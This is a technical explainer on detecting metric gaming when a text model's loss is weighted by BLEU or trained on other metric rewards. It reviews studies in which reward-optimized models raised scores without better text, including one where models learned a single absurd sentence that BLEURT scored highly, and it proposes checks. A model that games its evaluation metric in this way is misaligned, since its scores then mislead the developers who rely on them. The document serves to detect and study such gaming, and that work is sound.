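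The speech study also tested adding the reference to each group of sampled outputs, which brings GRPO close to a score-weighted loss. The reference has a BLEU of 1 against itself, so its advantage is positive unless every output matches it perfectly. When it is added to the four outputs with scores from 0.05 to 0.30, its advantage is 1.94 and theirs are all negative. The update then pushes the model towards the reference, with a weight that depends on BLEU, and away from all four outputs. Adding the reference improved BLEU for speech translation, which the model had already learned, and lowered it for question answering, which was new to it.

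## Checking whether the metric has been gamed

A model games a metric when its score rises without its text getting better. If the score-weighted run beats the continued cross-entropy run on BLEU across enough seeds, the developer knows that the weight raises BLEU, but not whether a cook would prefer the recipes. BLEU would rise whether the recipes had improved or the model had gamed the metric.

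A simple model gives an idea of how much of a gain is real. Write the score of a text as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its quality in the units of the score and $e$ is everything else the metric rewards, such as stock phrases. If $q$ and $e$ vary independently across texts, each along a bell curve, then favoring high-scoring texts raises quality, for each point of score, by

$$\frac{\Delta q}{\Delta s} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \rho^2$$

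Here $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $q$ and $e$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. If $\rho = 0.5$, only a quarter of the gain in score is an improvement in the text.

A held-out metric also has errors. If they are unrelated to the first metric's errors, the held-out metric rises only as much as quality does. But if the two metrics' errors vary equally widely and have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out metric rises by 0.63 for each one-point rise in the first metric's score, while quality still rises by only 0.25.

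*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference. It occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, to build and evaluate a model. The interference is direct if the metric picks among finished outputs, and indirect if it influences the model's parameters through training. Weighting the loss by BLEU is the indirect kind, which did less damage in the paper's experiments.

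### How exposed a score-weighted loss is

Nobody seems to have measured how much a BLEU-weighted loss raises BLEU without improving the text, so we can only reason from how the loss works. A policy gradient can reinforce any string the model samples, including nonsense that scores well on the metric. With non-negative weights, the score-weighted loss only pushes the model towards references, so the model is unlikely to drift into nonsense if people wrote them. The weakness of this loss is that the metric determines which references the model imitates most.

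With $f(s) = s$, the loss gives the most weight to references the model already matches well. Suppose 80 of every 100 training recipes follow a standard pattern and score 0.30 on average, while the other 20 are unusual and score 0.05. The unusual recipes then have 4% of the total weight instead of 20%. A model with limited capacity or training time will learn the standard pattern better and the unusual recipes worse. BLEU may well rise on a test set with the same mix, even though the model has become worse at the recipes it already handled badly.

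Smoothing can make the score favor short references. If the code adds one to every match count and every total, an output that shares no words with its reference scores 0.30 when both are four words long, but 0.03 when both are forty. Score weighting then gives the short example twelve times the weight of the long one, although the model failed completely on both.

The rule $f(s) = 1-s$ mildly reverses these preferences, raising the unusual recipes' share of the weight from 20% to 25%. It should therefore be less likely to narrow the model's writing, but it puts more weight on faulty references.

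The nearest published test uses filtering, which amounts to a weight of 1 for some references and 0 for the rest. Pombal and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters to translate on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples at random or took those that one of three learned metrics scored highest. These metrics are neural networks that rate a translation without a reference. The English–Chinese results were as follows:

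| Examples chosen by | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 21.70 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.16 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 24.16 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

On each metric, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on data selected with that metric. Filtering with xCOMET raised xCOMET by 5.3 points and CometKiwi by only 0.8. But BLEU wasn't used to select data and still rose with every filter, so filtering probably did improve the translations. A developer can't tell from these scores which filter is best, and this experiment had no human ratings.

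A BLEU weight should behave similarly, with some of the gain in BLEU reflecting better text and some only inflating the score. The comparison isn't exact, because the filters scored the training text, while a BLEU weight is usually based on the model's output.

### When people judged reward-trained models

Reward training carries a greater risk of gaming, and several studies have asked people to judge the results.

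Google's researchers trained translation models with cross-entropy until they converged, then rewarded them for GLEU. As *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports, the average BLEU of eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French but slipped from 24.67 to 24.60 for English–German. The researchers then combined the eight English–French models into one system. For 500 sentences, people rated four translations side by side, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect:

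| English–French translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

Reward training raised BLEU by 0.81 points, but the raters noticed no improvement. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: 500 sentences are too few, the BLEU gain is too small for people to notice, or BLEU doesn't match what people value.

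Moving from the phrase-based to the neural system raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At the same rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU points would raise the rating by roughly 0.14. If the difference between a sentence's two ratings has a standard deviation of about one point, the average difference over 500 sentences has a standard error of about 0.045, so an improvement of 0.14 would probably have been detectable. But the rate comes from two very different kinds of system, so it may not apply to a small change in one of them.

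Some of the BLEU gain also overlapped with the gain from a better decoder. On development data, reward training raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 when the decoder looked only for the most probable translation. When the decoder also corrected for length and untranslated source words, reward training raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.2, about half as much. Google left reward training out of its experiments on production data because of the doubts about its real benefit.

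Training a summarizer only to raise its metric has made its summaries harder to read. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) rewarded a news summarizer for ROUGE-L. Five people rated the readability of each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote it. Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-1 from 38.30 to 41.16, but readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18. Keeping some cross-entropy in the loss raised ROUGE-1 only to 39.87, but readability rose to 7.04. Cross-entropy on the references seems to have kept the text readable. This is some reassurance about the score-weighted loss, which consists entirely of cross-entropy on references.

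The amount of optimization also matters. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) generated several summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE. As they increased the number of candidates, human preference for the chosen summaries soon peaked, at a much lower level than when they used a reward model to choose. ROUGE matched their raters' preference on about 57% of pairs of summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, but on only about 50% of pairs from their best models, which is no better than chance.

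*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) compared BLEU with BLEURT, the learned score, as a reward. For each sentence, the method generated ten candidate translations, then raised the probability of the one with the highest reward relative to the one with the lowest. With the BLEURT reward, the Japanese–English model's BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75, so a developer using BLEU alone would have rejected it.

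People who compared it with the starting model saw little difference. They judged its translations more faithful to the meaning in 26% of cases and less faithful in 29%. These are the results for three language pairs together, with 50 sentences from each and three raters per sentence:

| Reward | Meaning: better / worse | Completeness: better / worse | Fluency: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 26% / 16% | 22% / 16% | 21% / 17% |
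| BLEURT | 24% / 22% | 23% / 17% | 21% / 21% |

Shu and colleagues argue that BLEURT is the better reward, and their BLEURT-trained models did slightly better than the BLEU-trained ones in head-to-head comparisons. But the BLEU-trained models had the larger advantage over the starting model in meaning, with roughly 39 wins to 24 losses. A result that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The raters also judged mainly by comparing each translation with the reference, and BLEU rewards similarity to the reference. Both sets of models were trained longer than the starting model, so comparing them with it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of longer training.

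BLEURT can fail completely when models are optimized harder for it. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used minimum risk training to raise BLEURT scores. Some models learned to write nearly the same absurd sentence for every input, because BLEURT scored it highly against almost any reference. Shu and colleagues' models didn't fail this badly, perhaps because they trained only briefly. Chang and colleagues' human evaluation of instruction-following models shows that rewarding BLEU doesn't always do harm either.

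A model trained with a score-weighted loss can't learn a universal sentence of this kind unless the sentence is among the references. More likely, the score will improve and readers will notice no difference, as in Google's experiment.

### Metric-tuned translation systems in 2025 and 2026

Many translation developers now use learned metrics to build their systems as well as to test them. One common method is minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the model writes many candidate translations and the software keeps the one that a metric rates most similar to the others. Pombal and colleagues tried this with 20 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter translation model, again for English–Chinese:

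| Candidate chosen by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised the COMET score by more than a point but lowered the other three scores in the table, with BLEU falling four points. Three further learned metrics, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, improved. To see what a genuine improvement looks like, Pombal and colleagues compared greedy translations from the 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter version. COMET and chrF, which counts matching runs of characters, gave the same translation the higher score in more than 70% of cases. When COMET was used to choose the translations, COMET rose and chrF fell in about a third of cases. The same distortion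 appeared when they compared COMET with human scores.

Translations chosen with BLEURT also had inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less so. The two metrics were trained on similar data, and their scores have a correlation of 0.75. Evaluating with COMET after tuning on BLEURT is therefore a weaker check for gaming than it seems.

The largest recent test comes from WMT, the yearly conference on machine translation, where people judge many competing systems. In 2025 an entry called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every human-evaluated language pair but one. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, using xCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report how it did with people:

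| English to | Automatic rank | Human rank | Human score (0–100) | Best machine's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The ranks are ranges where the differences between systems are not statistically significant, and they count the human translation as a competitor.

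The automatic ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and different language models as judges, so no metric in it was identical to a reward. The metrics evidently still overstated how good Shy-hunyuan-MT was. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the reward training may explain the gap, and they see similar drops for other systems that used metrics in training or to choose outputs. Still, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system in the track with restrictions on model size and openness, so the training can hardly have ruined it.

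The Arabic score probably has a simpler cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and metrics that aren't given the requested language variety wouldn't detect this.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned of a bias towards systems that use metrics to choose their outputs, before the human results were in. For the next round, WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, and that there would be no preliminary automatic ranking.

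WMT also tests the metrics themselves. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces the 2026 results for eight language pairs. Higher numbers mean better agreement with people, though the two columns use different scales:

| Metric | Ranking whole systems | Comparing single translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
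| spBLEU (BLEU on pieces of words) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

For whole systems, chrF, which counts matching character sequences, agreed with human judgments better than the learned metrics did. Two years earlier, CometKiwi had been more reliable than BLEU in the comparison of translation systems by Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues. Learned metrics may have become less reliable because so many teams now optimize for them, while few optimize for chrF. The test texts, languages and systems also changed, so the figures don't prove this.

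On single outputs, whose scores would set a loss weight, spBLEU's agreement is well below the language-model judge's.

### Running the checks

Each check compares the score-weighted run with the continued cross-entropy run, because extra epochs alone can change any of these properties. The length and fact checks take little effort, so they can run on every output, while people need to read only a sample.

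| Check | Sign of improvement | Sign of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out metrics of a different kind | They rise along with the trained score | Only closely related metrics rise, or others fall |
| Blind human comparison | Raters prefer the weighted run | Raters see no difference, or prefer the control, despite a clearly higher score |
| Length | The gain remains when lengths match | The gain disappears when lengths match |
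| Repetition and variety | Both stay near, or move towards, the values for human text | Stock phrases spread and outputs become more alike |
| Factual details | Quantities, times and temperatures are right at least as often | Word overlap rises while errors in these details increase |

No single row proves much on its own, because a drop in BLEU meant little in Shu and colleagues' Japanese–English test, and a drop in variety may not matter to someone who needs one correct translation.

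### Held-out metrics of a different kind

ROUGE, METEOR, chrF and CIDEr all reward overlap with the reference, as BLEU does, so each is a poor choice as the only held-out metric for a BLEU-weighted loss. The large CIDEr gain in the recipe-model experiment therefore doesn't rule out gaming. A learned metric such as COMET is more independent of BLEU. If a learned metric sets the weight instead, chrF is a more useful check than a second learned metric.

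Learned metrics can also be unreliable on unfamiliar subjects. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) found that translation metrics' agreement with people was only 0.78–0.83 on chemistry texts, compared with 0.96 between people. Most learned translation metrics were trained on few recipes, so a developer should first confirm that a metric rates good recipes better than deliberately damaged ones.

The size of the rise matters too, and the continued cross-entropy run gives a baseline for judging it, because it shows how the metrics move together when the loss is unweighted. Suppose the extra unweighted epochs raise BLEU by 1.6 and a learned metric by 0.8. If weighting the loss then adds another 0.9 BLEU but only 0.1 on the learned metric, most of its contribution is probably specific to BLEU. If it adds 0.4 or 0.5 on the learned metric, the gain looks much like the one from ordinary training.

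Pombal and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, MintAdjust. It learns to predict the suspect metric's score from several other metrics, using translations from models that the suspect metric did not influence. The prediction then replaces the suspect score for the tuned model. On WMT's 2024 data, MintAdjust ranked systems and single translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. A developer could train the same kind of predictor on the control's outputs and check whether the weighted model's BLEU exceeds the prediction. But such predictions tend to stay close to the average, so BLEU may slightly exceed them even when the improvement is genuine.

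### A blind comparison with the continued run

Raters should compare outputs from the two runs for the same input, in random order and without labels. Raters should see what the model saw, such as the title and ingredients, but not the reference. If they see the reference, they may reward similarity to it, as Shu and colleagues' raters may have done.

The number of comparisons depends on how strong a preference the developer hopes to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of $p$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs that raters don't call a tie has to be about

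$$n \approx \frac{\big(0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

This gives about 200 pairs for a 60% preference and 800 for a 55% preference, not counting ties. Shu and colleagues' raters saw no difference in more than half of the cases. If 60% of pairs are ties, the developer needs 500 pairs to get 200 decisions. Raters at WMT25 often needed around 80 seconds for a passage of about 100 words, so 500 pairs, or 1,000 short recipes, would take one person about 22 hours.

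When BLEU rises by 0.3 points, raters may prefer the new text too weakly for any affordable study to detect. In that case, the developer can report that the weight raises BLEU, but has no basis for saying it improves the text.

An overall preference may not show why raters preferred one model. Most WMT25 raters marked each error as minor or major before giving a score. The same method would show whether a weighted model writes smoother recipes with more wrong quantities. WMT also saved effort by picking the half of the test passages on which the systems' translations differed most. This also works for comparing two runs, but the resulting preference describes the passages where they differ, not the whole test set.

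Raters make mistakes too. A translation researcher who rechecked some of WMT's English–Serbian ratings found that raters had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. Some raters had penalized whole texts for using the Latin alphabet, giving them scores anywhere from 10 to 90. It helps to set clear rules for such cases and to have two people judge some of the same pairs.

### A language model as the judge

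A language model can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, and the best such judges now agree with people more closely than any other automatic metric in the WMT results. BLEU-weighted training doesn't use the judge, so the judge's judgments are more independent of the training than a BLEU score is.

A judge is no longer independent once a developer uses it for training or selection. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model built to grade text, to choose among Chinese–English translations. Prometheus 2's own rating of the translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Pombal and colleagues also cite evidence that language models favor outputs from their own family. A developer whose references came from one company's model should therefore use another company's model as the judge.

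A judge can give consistent scores that are still inaccurate. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* compares a judge called TransRubric with ten annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. When TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, its scores had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 15.6 across the ten annotators. But given two translations, it picked the one experts considered better only 59.9% of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and three of them did better than TransRubric. Repeating the judgment reduces random variation, but it can't correct an error that affects every run.

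A developer can test the judge for blind spots by changing one temperature, time or quantity in each of 100 good recipes, asking the judge to compare the two versions, and counting how often it detects the error. If it misses a temperature of 530 degrees half the time, its preference between two training runs is weak evidence of whether the recipes are safe to follow. The judge should also compare every pair in both orders, because some judges favor whichever text comes first.

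### Length, repetition and variety

Length alone can produce a large BLEU gain. If the control's outputs are 10% shorter than the references, the brevity penalty multiplies their score by 0.89. If weighting the loss brings the outputs up to full length without changing the n-gram precisions, a BLEU of 20.0 rises to 22.4. SacreBLEU prints the brevity penalty and the four precisions separately, which makes this effect easy to detect.

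Longer outputs may be a real improvement if the control tended to leave out the last step of a recipe. But if the weighted model only adds filler such as "serve and enjoy", it is gaming BLEU. Reading the last sentences of 50 outputs from each run should show which is happening. When the outputs are too long, trimming both runs to the same length gives a fair comparison, as it did in Solway's summarization experiment.

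To measure repetition, the developer can count the share of four-word sequences that already occurred earlier in the same output. A simple measure of variety between outputs is the number of distinct four-word sequences across the test set, divided by the total number of four-word sequences. This ratio falls as the amount of text grows, so both runs need the same total number of words. For tasks with many good answers, the developer should also sample several outputs for the same input, using the same temperature for both runs, and see how much they differ.

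The target for each of these numbers is its value in the human references. Suppose 30% of human recipes in the test set begin by preheating the oven, compared with 35% of the control's and 55% of the weighted model's. The weighted model has then moved away from how people write, even if its BLEU is higher. We would expect this from $f(s) = s$, since that rule gives the most weight to recipes with standard wording. Breaking the scores down by type of dish can confirm it, because a higher average can hide worse scores on unusual dishes if all of the gain comes from standard ones.

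### Quantities, times and other facts

Overlap scores are least useful when a text's correctness depends on a single word. For recipes, a short program can extract every number with its unit, convert the units to a standard form and compare the result with the reference. In the baking example, the reference contains 350 degrees and 30 minutes. The output with 530 degrees gets one of the two right. The paraphrase gets both, provided the program converts "half an hour" to 30 minutes. This reverses the ranking from BLEU and ROUGE-L.

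The accuracy of such details can change independently of the overlap scores. When Ottoborgo and colleagues changed the loss of their recipe model, it gave more accurate quantities but less accurate times, while ROUGE-1 fell slightly. The developer should therefore report the accuracy of each type of detail separately.

A mismatch with the reference isn't always an error, because another recipe for the same dish may use a cooler oven and a longer time. Using only the input and general knowledge, the program can check whether the steps use every listed ingredient and no others, and whether each temperature is plausible for the dish. People can then review the cases it flags. For translations and summaries, the program can compare names, dates and numbers with the source text instead of the reference.

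Serious errors may be rare, and a small sample can miss them. If raters find no dangerous instruction in $n$ recipes, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 200 recipes, that is 1.5%.
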